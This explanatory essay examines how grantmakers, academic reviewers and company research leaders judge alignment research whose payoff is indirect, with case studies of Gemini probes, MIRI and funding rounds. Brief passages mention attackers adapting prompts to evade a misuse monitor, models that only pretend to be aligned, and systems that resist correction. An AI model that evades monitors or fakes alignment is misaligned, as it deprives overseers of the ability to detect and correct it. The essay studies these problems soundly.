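# How funders and outside researchers judge alignment research whose payoff is indirect

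## Research meant to build understanding, and the people who judge it

AI alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems do what people want. Some of it produces techniques that companies can use, such as filters, monitors and training methods, and some produces understanding, such as a mathematical account of what an agent is or an explanation of what happens inside a neural network. Understanding lowers the risk from AI only if someone later acts on it. Grantmakers, academic reviewers and the heads of research teams at AI companies have to decide whether to support the work long before that happens.

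A grantmaker with money for one more project might have to choose between two applications. One team wants to build a monitor that catches people who use a chatbot to prepare cyberattacks. The other wants to work out how neural networks generalise, that is, why they behave as they do on inputs unlike those in their training data.

Google already runs something like this monitor. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes they built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer. The model computes those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running it. The team counted the harmless requests that the probe flagged and the attacks that it missed. Its best probes did about as well as a full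 language model at the same job, for less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Older designs did badly on long prompts, partly because averaging over a long text dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage, and the team got better results by scoring the most suspicious piece of text instead. Attackers who adapted their prompts to the monitor still got through about as often as before. A grantmaker can ask for numbers like these within a year and use them to judge what the grant achieved.

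Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make the best case for the theory in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They argue that a "mechanics" of learning is taking shape, a mathematical theory that predicts broad quantities, such as a network's error, from the way people train it. They also set out ten open directions that they expect such a theory to solve in the next decade. They argue that the theory would help safety because regulators can hardly govern a technology that nobody can describe, and because it would give other safety research firmer foundations. Parts of the theory already work, such as rules for carrying training settings over from small models to large ones. These rules are real evidence of progress that funders can check today, but they mostly help engineers train better models and don't yet let funders check the claims about safety.

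Research has an *indirect payoff* when its benefit comes only through later work or decisions that use the understanding gained. This is a matter of degree. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to find out what the middle layers of a network represent, and a decade later a commercial product uses the same idea as a safeguard. Other projects start out somewhere in between. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, announced a grant to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford. They study an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training) whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. They can test fairly soon whether it trains large models well. It is harder to find out whether it lets anyone steer training away from a misaligned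 model, and developers would still have to adopt it. A *theory of change* sets out explicitly, step by step, how a piece of research is expected to reduce risk.

### Three agendas and what they hope to understand

Funders and outside researchers usually judge a *research agenda*, a set of connected questions that a person or group pursues over several years, rather than a single result on its own.

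*Agent foundations* is mathematical and philosophical research on what an ideal reasoner or decision-maker is. The best-known organization doing it is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose work Open Philanthropy, then one of its funders, reviewed in 2016 and 2017. In *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, MIRI asks how an agent with limited resources in the physical world would reason optimally. Textbook theories of rational choice tend to assume a reasoner that has unlimited time to compute and stands outside the world it reasons about, which is not true of any real machine. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) hopes to find exact concepts, such as that of a corrigible agent (one that lets people correct it or switch it off), and to prove theorems about them that would help engineers build such systems. The daily work is reading mathematics and trying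 to prove things, and Altair has never felt the need for an experiment.

*Mechanistic interpretability* tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations, which form during training rather than being written by programmers. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) split the work into three steps: break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess. They describe a small network that learned modular addition, the kind of sum one does on a clock face. It used a method based on the Fourier transform instead of adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers understood this method only after they took the network apart.

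Breaking a network into parts is hard because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a tool for getting round this. It turns the list of activations x at one point in the network into a much longer list of feature strengths f, and then rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the original from f. In a common version, researchers train it to make this quantity small:

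‖x − x̂‖² + c · Σ|fᵢ|

The first term is the rebuilding error. The second, whose weight c the researchers choose, pushes most features to zero on any one input. The researchers hope that each feature that stays active has a meaning, such as a particular person or an emotion. The formula has no term for meaning, so someone has to check for it separately.

Sharkey and colleagues set a demanding standard for understanding a network. They say that knowledge of its mechanisms should let someone predict what it does, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal. In January 2025 they thought the field still had a long way to go on most of its goals. Simon and colleagues note that the field has since divided into *ambitious* interpretability, which aims to understand a network fully, and *pragmatic* interpretability, which uses partial understanding on concrete safety problems.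 Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved towards the pragmatic side.

Researchers who apply learning theory to alignment study how the data and the training procedure determine what a network will do in new situations. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* starts from the fact that infinitely many functions fit the same training data but differ everywhere else. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) conclude that good test results are not enough to show that a widely used system is safe, because two networks can do equally well in training yet compute their answers in quite different ways and behave differently on new tasks.

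Their main tool is singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. Each candidate solution has a loss ℓ, which measures how badly it fits the data, and a complexity λ. After n examples, an ideal Bayesian learner gives more probability to the solution with the lower value of, roughly,

n · ℓ + λ · log n

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a crude and misaligned solution has a loss 0.01 higher than the intended one and a complexity 10 lower. After 1,000 examples, the crude solution loses 10 points for its worse fit and gains 69 for its simplicity, so its overall score is much better. The intended solution overtakes it only after about 9,100 examples. A developer could therefore supply data that point to the right behaviour and still get the wrong one. But most of the theorems concern the ideal Bayesian learner, not the procedure companies use to train networks.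 Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this but say the theory has been a useful guide in experiments on real networks.

### Who judges, and what they can see

Grantmakers decide whether a project starts. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the fund gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, in grants of between £50,000 and £1 million, with money from governments, philanthropies and AI companies. Grantmakers can judge a project by the argument that its question matters, the progress so far, and the people doing the work. A young agenda has made little progress, so the decision depends mostly on the argument and the people. Philanthropic and public funders are useful largely because they do not need a financial return. Schmidt Sciences, in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, observes that commercial incentives for basic safety science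 are often weak, especially where the benefits are diffuse or far off. But philanthropic and public funders still answer to donors or ministers, who want to know what the money achieved.

Judging what a grant or result achieved means estimating its *counterfactual impact*, the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project and states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that the gift didn't change the selection process but paid for more of the projects that had already passed it. The gift's impact therefore depends on the last few projects on the list rather than the average one, and even those count only if nobody else would have paid for them. With theory, someone else might also find the result anyway, in which case the grant only made it arrive sooner. Simon and colleagues consider an extreme form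 of this worry, that AI will understand itself before people do. They reply that theory is already useful, that human experts will probably stay involved in the breakthroughs, and that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can follow. The second reply is a forecast, and AI's progress in mathematics during 2026 has made it look less certain.

Academic reviewers judge the work later, once there is a manuscript. They decide whether a journal or conference accepts it, and hiring committees and grantmakers then rely on the resulting publication record. Reviewers can check a proof or an experiment, but they mostly cannot see the wider research agenda, and nobody requires them to ask whether the work will reduce a risk from AI. Their preferences still shape the research. Simon and colleagues warn newcomers that conferences tend to reward technical complexity and undervalue simplicity, and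 that authors feel pressure to add some engineering benefit. They write from their experience of submitting such papers and offer no measurements.

Research leaders in AI companies see the work more closely than any other judges. They can follow progress week by week, they know the researchers, and they can test ideas on models that outsiders cannot get. They decide how to divide staff and computing power, and can end an agenda as easily as they began it. They are also responsible for a product. OpenAI sees its own strength in alignment work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, and wants much safety work to stay close to how models are built and deployed. It looks to independent researchers for conceptual and "blue-sky" ideas that may not fit any one organisation's roadmap. This division of labour is reasonable, but it gives company research leaders the least reason of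 any judges to wait for a distant payoff.

### Why the usual signals are weak

A company that installs a bad monitor will eventually find out, but nobody installs a theory of agency, so no customer will complain if it is wrong. Funders could rely on expert opinion instead, but the experts are few and they know each other. The review by Sharkey and colleagues, written for the funder Schmidt Sciences, has 29 authors. Three of them also worked on the Gemini probes, two co-wrote *You Are What You Eat*, and another co-wrote the paper on learning mechanics. A grantmaker who wants an informed opinion on any of these agendas may well end up asking an applicant's co-author or rival.

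Slow payoffs also make this research hard to judge. Linear probes are a success, but they took about ten years to go from a diagnostic tool to a product. A funder who looked at them after three years would have found some interesting papers and no safer system, the same result as three years of an agenda that will never lead anywhere.

The hardest problem is that much of this research concerns machines that do not exist yet. Altair accepts that there are no powerful agents to experiment on, and thinks current models do not show the phenomenon in question. One reader commented under the essay that humans and today's somewhat agentic models do exist, and asked why anyone should fund a theory of agency that tells us nothing about either, or trust it about the first dangerous systems. Another reader pointed to Turing machines and information theory, which began as pure thought. The first reader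 answered that such ideas earned their standing only after people had checked them against the world. The history supports both readers, since the thinking often came first and the checking later. Funders have to decide before the checking is done, and the first reader's objection is strongest when a researcher cannot name any observation that would count against the theory. Interpretability researchers can study real networks, but they still face a milder version of the problem. UK AISI's *Interpretability* asks how anyone could argue that lie-detection methods that work on current models will also work on future ones.

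Judges in this position tend to favour what they can check. *Legible research* is research whose quality and relevance an outsider can check with limited time and background. The Gemini probes are legible because they have stated error rates and a price. A theorem in agent foundations is only partly legible, because a mathematician can verify the proof but the theorem's relevance depends on whether its definitions fit any real machine. *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) instead applies the word to safety problems that company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand, and so are unlikely to leave unsolved when they deploy a system. Most executives can grasp that a chatbot might pass its tests and then misbehave in use, but very few could judge a paper on singular learning theory that tries to explain why.

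Researchers can make their progress easier to check with a *proxy task*, an objective task on today's models whose result should track progress towards a goal that nobody can test yet. For instance, they might hide a secret goal in a model and see whether an interpretability team can find it. The risk is *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what people wanted it to measure once it becomes a target. Schmidt Sciences complains that many safety tests for AI systems are easy to "train to", and researchers can do the same with a proxy task. If a team's next grant depended on the reconstruction error of its sparse autoencoders, it could lower the error by letting more features switch on at once, which would probably make the features harder to interpret.

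## Stating how the research is supposed to help

A theory of change breaks the question of whether a piece of research will make AI safer into smaller questions that different people can answer. For alignment research, there are usually three. The first is success, or whether the research achieves its own goals. The second is transfer, or whether the result carries over from the toy problem or small model where the researchers found it to the AI systems that could do serious harm. The third is adoption, or whether the developers of those systems hear of the result and use it in time. The research reduces risk only if the answer to all three is yes.

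Each link needs its own kind of test. A mathematician can check a proof, and an outside team can rerun an experiment. To test transfer, researchers can try the result on increasingly large models and see whether it weakens, although the last step, to systems nobody has built, remains a guess. To test adoption, a funder can ask developers what they would need before they used such a result. The Gemini probes were easy to adopt because they take so little compute, whereas developers might not have adopted a more accurate but much slower monitor.

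### A chain from MIRI's own account

MIRI's work on theorem provers is a good example because MIRI's leader wrote down what the work was for and answered sceptical experts point by point. A theorem prover is a program that helps people build mathematical proofs and checks every step. Engineers use them to prove that other software works as intended. An AI system that rewrites itself would need to trust its successor's proofs, so it would have to reason about its own methods of proof. Gödel's theorems rule this out in full generality, but MIRI researchers implemented a limited version in a theorem prover called HOL.

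Replying to people who had reviewed the paper for Open Philanthropy, Nate Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, explained that MIRI had no plan to build AI out of theorem provers. The aim was to nudge researchers in program verification towards tools for safety-critical systems that adapt. Written out, the chain runs:

1. MIRI shows that a theorem prover can usefully reason about its own proofs.
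2. Verification researchers take this up and build tools for systems that change themselves.
3. The tools help people design the safety-critical parts of advanced AI.
4. The developers of advanced AI use them in time.

Soares states everything except the last step, which the plan needs anyway.

The research could fail on technical grounds. An outside reviewer pointed out that the team had not tried the method on any self-updating program and seemed to lack a working checker for the proofs inside the prover. The method might also break down unpredictably at scale. Soares agreed and added that the follow-up project was going slowly because HOL itself needed work. A funder can settle such doubts by paying for the missing case study.

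Verification researchers could also ignore the result. Soares thought they might not build such tools unless somebody pushed them to, and he hoped MIRI could do so because Ramana Kumar, who led the follow-up, was a major contributor to HOL. That is a weak reason to expect a research community to change direction. After a few years, though, it is easy to check whether it has by looking for people outside MIRI who have taken up the problem.

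The reviewers had deeper doubts about whether the results would apply to future AI. One of Open Philanthropy's own advisers expected future AI to reason by rules of thumb and use logic only where it helps, so a problem about formal proof might never come up. Soares agreed that advanced AI would almost certainly not run on logic, but he answered that rules of thumb approximate some ideal way of reasoning, and if the ideal doesn't work, the approximation probably won't work well either. This is a reasonable argument for studying how a system can reason about itself, but a weaker one for building verification tools, because Soares also agreed with a reviewer that people most likely won't be able to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build.

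Soares guessed that two beliefs explained most of the remaining disagreement. He thought that aligning very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning would be harder than the advisers expected, and that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI comes first more easily than they expected. The hope of changing the course of AI bears directly on adoption, and events have gone against it so far. Ten years later, the leading systems are large neural networks, and researchers are still far from understanding how they reason. Writing out the chain turned a vague dispute about relevance into specific claims that people could argue about and partly check, though it did not settle who was right in 2016.

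### What the multiplication can tell a funder

A funder can also put a probability on each link. The numbers in this table are invented. Each probability assumes that the earlier links have held. The two projects cost the same, and the payoff is the reduction in risk if every link holds, in arbitrary units.

| | Success | Transfer | Adoption in time | Chance of all three | Payoff | Expected value |
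|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect agenda | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.018 | 10 | 0.18 |
| Direct technique | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.126 | 1 | 0.126 |

The indirect agenda has the higher expected value even though it has less than a 2% chance of ever helping, because its payoff is ten times as large. But halving the probability of any one link cuts that value to 0.09, which is below the direct technique's. Lowering the chance of adoption from 0.3 to 0.2 is also enough, since it cuts the value to 0.12. Nobody can tell 0.2 from 0.3 when estimating whether companies will use a theory that does not exist yet, and the payoff of 10 is just as much of a guess. A funder shouldn't use a calculation like this to choose between the two.

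The calculation is more useful for thinking about a single project. Because the links multiply, doubling any of them doubles the value, so researchers should work on whichever link is easiest to improve. For a team of theorists, that might mean spending a month with engineers at an AI company instead of proving another theorem. The calculation also shows the value of learning early whether the indirect research will succeed. Success would raise its expected value from 0.18 to 0.9, and failure would lower it to zero. A small grant to find out can be worthwhile even when the whole programme is a gamble.

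People can also lower the estimate by adding links. Suppose a critic splits adoption into hearing of the result, trusting it and finding time to install it, and gives each a probability of 0.5, which sounds fair. The chance of adoption falls from 0.3 to 0.125 and the agenda's value to 0.075, although nobody has learned anything new. The critic has probably forgotten that developers who have heard of a method and trust it are more likely to find time for it.

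An account of how research will help can also err in the opposite direction, by leaving out routes that nobody has thought of. In 2016 Alain and Bengio could hardly have predicted that linear probes would help Google detect requests for cyberattacks, so even an honest account would have missed this important use. The problem is greatest for research that aims at understanding, because so many later projects can draw on it. Some of the missing routes lead to harm. For example, a better theory of how networks learn could also help companies build dangerous systems sooner.

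### Theories of change across the field

People seldom attach numbers to their theories of change, and many of these theories are not chains of steps. Arb Research's annual survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, organises about 800 links to papers, posts and other material by research agenda. For most agendas, it gives a short theory of change and lists the people involved, the funders and recent outputs.

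*Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, is one of the entries closest to a chain. Arb Research writes the steps with arrows between them. Researchers find techniques that supervise better than today's training on human feedback, track whether these fail as models become more capable, and then use them to keep stronger systems aligned while measuring where they break. Tracking failures as models improve is a test of transfer, but the plan does not address adoption.

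The entries for research on understanding have larger gaps between the work and its intended benefit. Developmental interpretability uses singular learning theory, among other tools, to study how structure forms in a network during training. Arb Research's explanation starts from the claim that these structures leave traces people can interpret and ends with researchers predicting dangerous capabilities and stepping in early, but a lot has to happen in between. For a small agenda on how humans learn, with an estimated four full-time workers, the reasoning is that people learn trust and honesty, so if researchers understood how, "maybe we can get future AI systems to learn them".

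Elsewhere Arb Research lists assumptions instead of steps. *Inference-time* (2025) covers steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it runs. *Inoculation prompting* (2025) covers asking a model for mild misbehaviour during training so that it does not learn a general habit of behaving badly. Both entries give the same theory of change, word for word, which assumes, among other things, that progress is smooth, that models learn roughly human concepts and that a model cannot easily deceive people without practice. The list is useful to critics because each assumption is a place where the plan could fail and where they could look for evidence. It does not help a funder choose between steering and inoculation prompting, because it is the same for both.

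Arb Research also sorts agendas by the problem they address. In *Orthodox Problems* (2025), it links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values and only six to the tendency of capable systems to resist correction. These counts show which problems researchers are trying to solve, but not whether they will succeed.

The Shallow Review table of all agendas labels how bad a situation each agenda is meant to handle. The nine theory agendas, including agent foundations, all aim at pessimistic or worst-case conditions, while 16 of the 25 agendas that work on a model's behaviour from outside aim at the average case. The payoff of theory therefore depends heavily on how hard alignment turns out to be. A funder who expects ordinary methods to fail should rate that payoff much higher than one who expects them to work, even if both agree on every step by which the research is supposed to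 help.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* is a better guide to who is working on what than to whether their plans are sound. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, has no specialist knowledge of most of the areas, and admits that it mostly captures work that people can already write a paper about. In the comments on the forum LessWrong, someone from the company AE Studio reported that the three outputs listed in its entry had working links but invented titles, and that the listed critique did not exist. The commenter suspected that a language model had produced the errors. Arb Research told another reader that people had written the whole review, and pointed to a note on how language models had been used. A funder who needs a theory of change for a grant decision should get it from the researchers.

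### Working backward and following a puzzle

Researchers can write a theory of change before or after they choose a project. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, prefers to start with one. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes first asking what it would take for advanced AI to go well. The next steps are to choose a goal that would help, such as making models believe nobody is testing them, and then to find a proxy task to work on today.

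Soares wrote that MIRI's researchers imagined designing an aligned AI with a computer the size of Jupiter and looked for obstacles that they could not overcome even in principle. When they found one, they investigated it to see where it led. In most cases, he wrote, they did not choose their research directions by "backchaining from imagined disaster scenarios".

The two approaches are closer than they sound. MIRI began with the goal of an aligned AI and worked backward as far as a list of obstacles. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) leaves room for curiosity. It suggests that researchers explore freely for a limited time and then check whether what they found helps with a measurable task. Nanda's team aims for a good signal within two weeks. The approaches differ mainly in how people decide to stop. Soares said that choosing a thread was very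 much a matter of mathematical intuition, which is hard to pass on, and hoped that a track record would make the choices easier to judge later.

MIRI's puzzle-led approach produced two papers, each with a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has proved. One method respected logic, so the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims never added up to more than 1. The other learned from patterns, so after enough digits of π it gave equal probabilities to a distant digit being 5 or 3. Soares found neither paper compelling alone. But the simple methods behind them turned out to be incompatible, and trying to combine them led MIRI to a much more general theory. It is hard to imagine anyone who worked backward from a disaster asking for either paper. The episode is good evidence that following puzzles produces interesting mathematics, but transfer and adoption remained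 as uncertain as before.

### Ngo's objection and the replies

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thinks the habit of reasoning from theories of change can itself do damage. In a December 2025 comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he wrote that it steers people away from important scientific discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He added, in what he called a provocative version of the claim, that identifying a theory of change in advance is nearly impossible for the most important breakthroughs. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how mechanics or evolution would change the world, then doing so before they had invented the theory, and then considering only plans that would work within ten years. He also complained that much of the field had become "marginalist" and seemed to have given up on the deeper problem.

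Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that some people believe marginalist work can reduce the risk substantially. He argued that almost all progress in the world happens that way, so anyone who thinks it could be enough here should generally prefer it. Another commenter, who agreed, did not expect anything to "solve" alignment and thought that a big theoretical shift might reduce the risk even more or might waste a lot of time.

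Ngo then took back the word "marginalist" because he had used it for two different complaints. He thought some people had stopped trying to make models more aligned and were mainly producing evidence to persuade politicians. Others were still working on alignment, but as engineers, for instance by monitoring a model's written reasoning. Ngo wanted more science, meaning work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would let people know beforehand that a solution works. He did not believe that everyone would die without it, and put the chance of doom below 50%. But he thought engineering would help only with luck and could easily do harm, while agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability were almost the only parts of the field that seemed reliably good.

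Shah kept his view and restated it for engineering, noting that Ngo uses the word to cover a lot of academic work that most people would call science. He also found Ngo's position odd. Shah pictures the chance of success as an S-shaped curve, nearly flat where the situation is hopeless or already safe and steep in between. On the steep part, many ordinary improvements should help. He allowed that small improvements would do little if there were a 70% chance that success is almost certain and a 30% chance that failure is, or if people could not tell improvements from mistakes. Shah thought few people held either view, but Ngo comes close to the second when he says the effects of safety tests and governance are hard to call good or bad.

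Ngo's examples are weak evidence for a funder, because Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded. Many curious people followed puzzles that led nowhere, and a funder would need to know how many. Even if no great discovery had a theory of change, a project without one could still be very unlikely to produce a great discovery. Ngo is also too generous to the agendas he likes. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity drove much of AI's progress and so helped create the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand cognition and that deep learning researchers put this aside to improve measurable performance, though he admitted that such stories are easy to construct in hindsight. But learning theory is also an attempt to understand, and so far it has mostly helped engineers.

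Shah's claim about progress has problems too. He offered no measurement, and progress would be hard to measure because most steps can be small but depend on a few large ones. The Gemini probes, for instance, were careful engineering built on older basic research. The argument for how direct work helps can also lack its last step. In *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?*, a commenter could imagine ambitious interpretability guaranteeing that an AI reports its beliefs honestly, and asked what the equivalent was for pragmatic interpretability. Anyone who answers that many partial safeguards add up has to show that they do.

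Part of the dispute is only about how many people should do each kind of work. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected science might produce the largest discoveries and want some of the field to pursue it, but they think too many interpretability researchers already do. The rough staffing estimates in the Shallow Review table offer some support to both sides. An estimated 100 to 200 full-time workers take networks apart to see how they work, compared with 30 to 60 in pragmatic interpretability, but no theory agenda with an estimate has more than ten.

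David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, answered the DeepMind team in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) with the story of Galileo, who improved the telescope and showed Venice's senators that it could pick out distant ships. They doubled his salary. Bau said Galileo then pointed it at the sky for no practical reason. A reader objected that Galileo had long been working on the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help. Bau agreed, adding that Copernicus had proposed that the Earth moves around the Sun and that most philosophers did not believe it.

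Galileo could not have forecast how discovering Jupiter's moons would help anyone, but he could have named the question he cared about and the kind of observation that would bear on it. Researchers in agent foundations can do the same. Altair, for example, cannot know which company would use a theorem about corrigible agents, but can state what the theorem would prove and under which assumptions. A funder can judge that statement before paying for the work, but would still have to guess whether anyone will build an agent that fits the assumptions.

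## How funders screen proposals

Funders often make their first decision about a project after reading a page or two. The first round of the Alignment Project, the international fund led by UK AISI, is a good example because UK AISI published its criteria, timetable and answers to applicants' questions.

### One proposal in the Alignment Project

Applicants to the Alignment Project in 2025 had to submit an expression of interest. Two mathematicians hoping to prove when a network that behaves well in training will continue to do so afterwards, for example, would have had up to 500 words to describe the problem, 500 for what they would deliver and when, and 200 for the budget. They would also have had to list their five most relevant earlier outputs. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, set out five criteria for judging these forms.

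| Criterion | What UK AISI asked for | How the two mathematicians would do |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that fits the fund's priorities | Well, since filling a gap in knowledge counts |
| Feasibility | Clear objectives, methods and expected outcomes, with a realistic schedule and budget | Less well, since they don't yet know which theorems are true |
| Innovation | An original approach that goes beyond small improvements | Well |
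| Actionability | Tangible outputs and a route by which the findings reach people who can use them | Worst, since papers count as outputs but the route may be long |
| Team capability | Expertise, a track record, clear roles and a justified budget | Well, if reviewers give credit for work in another field |

UK AISI told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it had no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and long-term effects. But it said that proposals which clearly showed relevance, feasibility and practical impact were most likely to be shortlisted. Mathematicians whose work has an indirect payoff can only argue that it will have a practical impact. Applicants also had to pass all five criteria, so a highly original proposal could still fail if it was vague about how the work would be used.

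A theorist can reduce this problem by also proposing a test that will give results sooner. Silverstein and Ganguli, the Stanford researchers working on the predictable optimiser, will also test whether changing one part of the network speeds up training, and UK AISI should know the answer by the end of the grant.

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. Its "research sponsors" reviewed the applications. The planned timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the results. If every applicant had used the full word limit, the sponsors would have had almost a million words to read in that week. The sponsors then spent several weeks helping the shortlisted applicants improve their theories of change, plans and budgets.

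Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The UK AI Security Institute kept the sponsors off the final panel because they might have favoured the projects they had helped. Each organisation that put money into the fund could also score proposals by its own criteria. Sixty projects received grants. They came from eight countries, according to the British government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026).

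About one applicant in eight passed the first stage, and about six in ten of those passed the second. The sponsors therefore did most of the selecting, from short outlines, and the independent panel chose only among proposals the sponsors already liked. The help with theories of change came too late for most of the people who needed it. A mathematician from outside the field may have a good idea but not know how to connect it to a risk from AI, and UK AISI gave rejected applicants no individual feedback.

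Some projects with an indirect payoff did win funding. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT won a grant to apply the theory of incentives and information to AI. One part of the project is about "memory design", the implications of developers being able to make an AI system forget things on purpose. They hope to give policymakers and developers principled tools, but other people would have to turn the theory into rules or products. An outsider can't tell whether such projects had a worse chance than others without knowing what the rejected applicants proposed.

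Grant terms also suit some research better than others. The UK AI Security Institute recommended that most projects last 6 to 24 months. It pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones, and checks at the end whether they have delivered everything they promised. These terms are reasonable for an experiment but awkward for researchers who explore a puzzle, as MIRI's did, because they cannot list in advance what they will find.

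In February 2026, UK AISI said applications for a second round would open that summer. It now says on its website that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. UK AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for future rounds, so those who did may have nowhere to submit them. Several members of the team that ran the fund, including UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, have founded Resolution, a nonprofit that combines alignment theory with experiments.

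### What other funders look for

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025, instead told researchers which subjects it wanted. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months and listed 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy marked eight as favourites, including ways to catch models that only pretend to be aligned, and said it would set a high bar for three others. It acknowledged that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew and was not an objective ranking of what mattered most.

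Two of the three areas with a high bar were conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI and "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The high bar seems at odds with Open Philanthropy's own argument in the same call. Open Philanthropy expected many current safety techniques to break down as AI improved, and thought a solution would probably need fundamental research towards a more principled theory. It said such slow research might still be ready in time if AI took many years to become dangerous, society decided to slow AI down, or AI assistants sped up the research.

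Open Philanthropy did not explain its high bar for conceptual proposals. The most likely reason is that evaluators find it hard to tell good ones from bad ones, so they want to see something exceptional before they take the risk. This keeps out bad proposals, but also good ones from people who cannot yet prove themselves. One commenter under *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI* was sad that so little of the call was about building AI that does what its developer intends, but did not expect much from the moonshots either.

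The two mathematicians would have had a reasonable chance here, because theory about why models generalise well or badly was one of the ordinary funding areas. They could have sent in 300 words and expected an answer within two weeks. If the answer was encouraging, a fuller plan and a short video call would often have been enough for a small grant.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes faster grantmaking with much more money. The funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field were $168 million in 2024 and are expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for one institute 12 days after its first conversation with the founder, the Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman.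 The institute encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution, more than four times what the Alignment Project gave to its 60 projects combined. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmed grant. Of the total, $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Resolution is pursuing several lines of theory and experiment and says that all of them could fail.

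The funder that set a high bar for moonshots in its open call later made its largest funding commitment to an organisation that focuses on theory. Evaluators who cannot judge a distant payoff can still judge the people, and Irving and Tsimerman have outstanding records. This approach does little for an unknown researcher with an equally good idea. When a project needs fewer approvals, one enthusiastic grantmaker can push through an unusual proposal more easily, but fewer people are there to notice a mistake.

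The AI Risk Mitigation Fund is the most explicit about funding work without a clear theory of change. *Our grantmaking process* says that the fund's managers prefer to see one but will fund work without it if they think the work is good enough. If success would be very valuable, they will back projects that will probably fail, and they count what a grant would teach them as a benefit. They also try to screen out work that might make AI progress much faster, which could exclude learning theory because it is useful to engineers.

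One manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers can then add scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average is above a threshold of about 2.5 to 3. The Long-Term Future Fund, where the team worked before, has used the same scale. Averaging works against the fund's stated preference for risky projects. With a threshold of 2.5, a proposal with scores of 5, 4 and −2 fails with an average of 2.3, but one with no strong supporter can pass with scores of 3, 3 and 2.

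The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, tries to avoid this. It asks several recommenders to estimate how valuable a grant to each applicant would be and how quickly the value falls as the grant gets larger. A computer program uses these estimates to suggest how to divide the money, and the donors can adjust the result. The fund designed the method to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone quite likes. The proposal with scores of 5, 4 and −2 would do much better under this method, which risks funding projects that a sceptic was right to mark down.

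Schmidt Sciences wants ambitious research that could shape the field and methods that will stay useful as AI changes, which favours basic science with distant benefits. But it also wants safety tests that have been shown to predict how systems behave once deployed, and most of its featured projects study today's models and agents. Theoretical work with a long-term goal fits the programme if it also explains something about current systems.

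OpenAI gave about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, which pays for exploratory research that OpenAI could try to do itself. The company accepts that today's main methods may stop working as AI improves, or that a breakthrough may change the alignment problem, and it wants outside researchers to have worked on other approaches by then. This is a sensible hedge against its own mistakes, but a small one for a company of its size. The founders of Resolution are more critical of AI companies, and believe that safety research inside them has narrowed to too few approaches, almost all of them experimental.

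### Should funders use scoring rubrics?

Some critics say that AI safety funders rely too much on intuition. They want funders to use a written rubric that states how many points each criterion is worth and how applicants earn them. The most detailed criticism came in 2025 from the head of an AI policy group that several of these funders had turned down. The rejection letters gave either general impressions of the group's strengths and weaknesses or no reasons, and none included a score.

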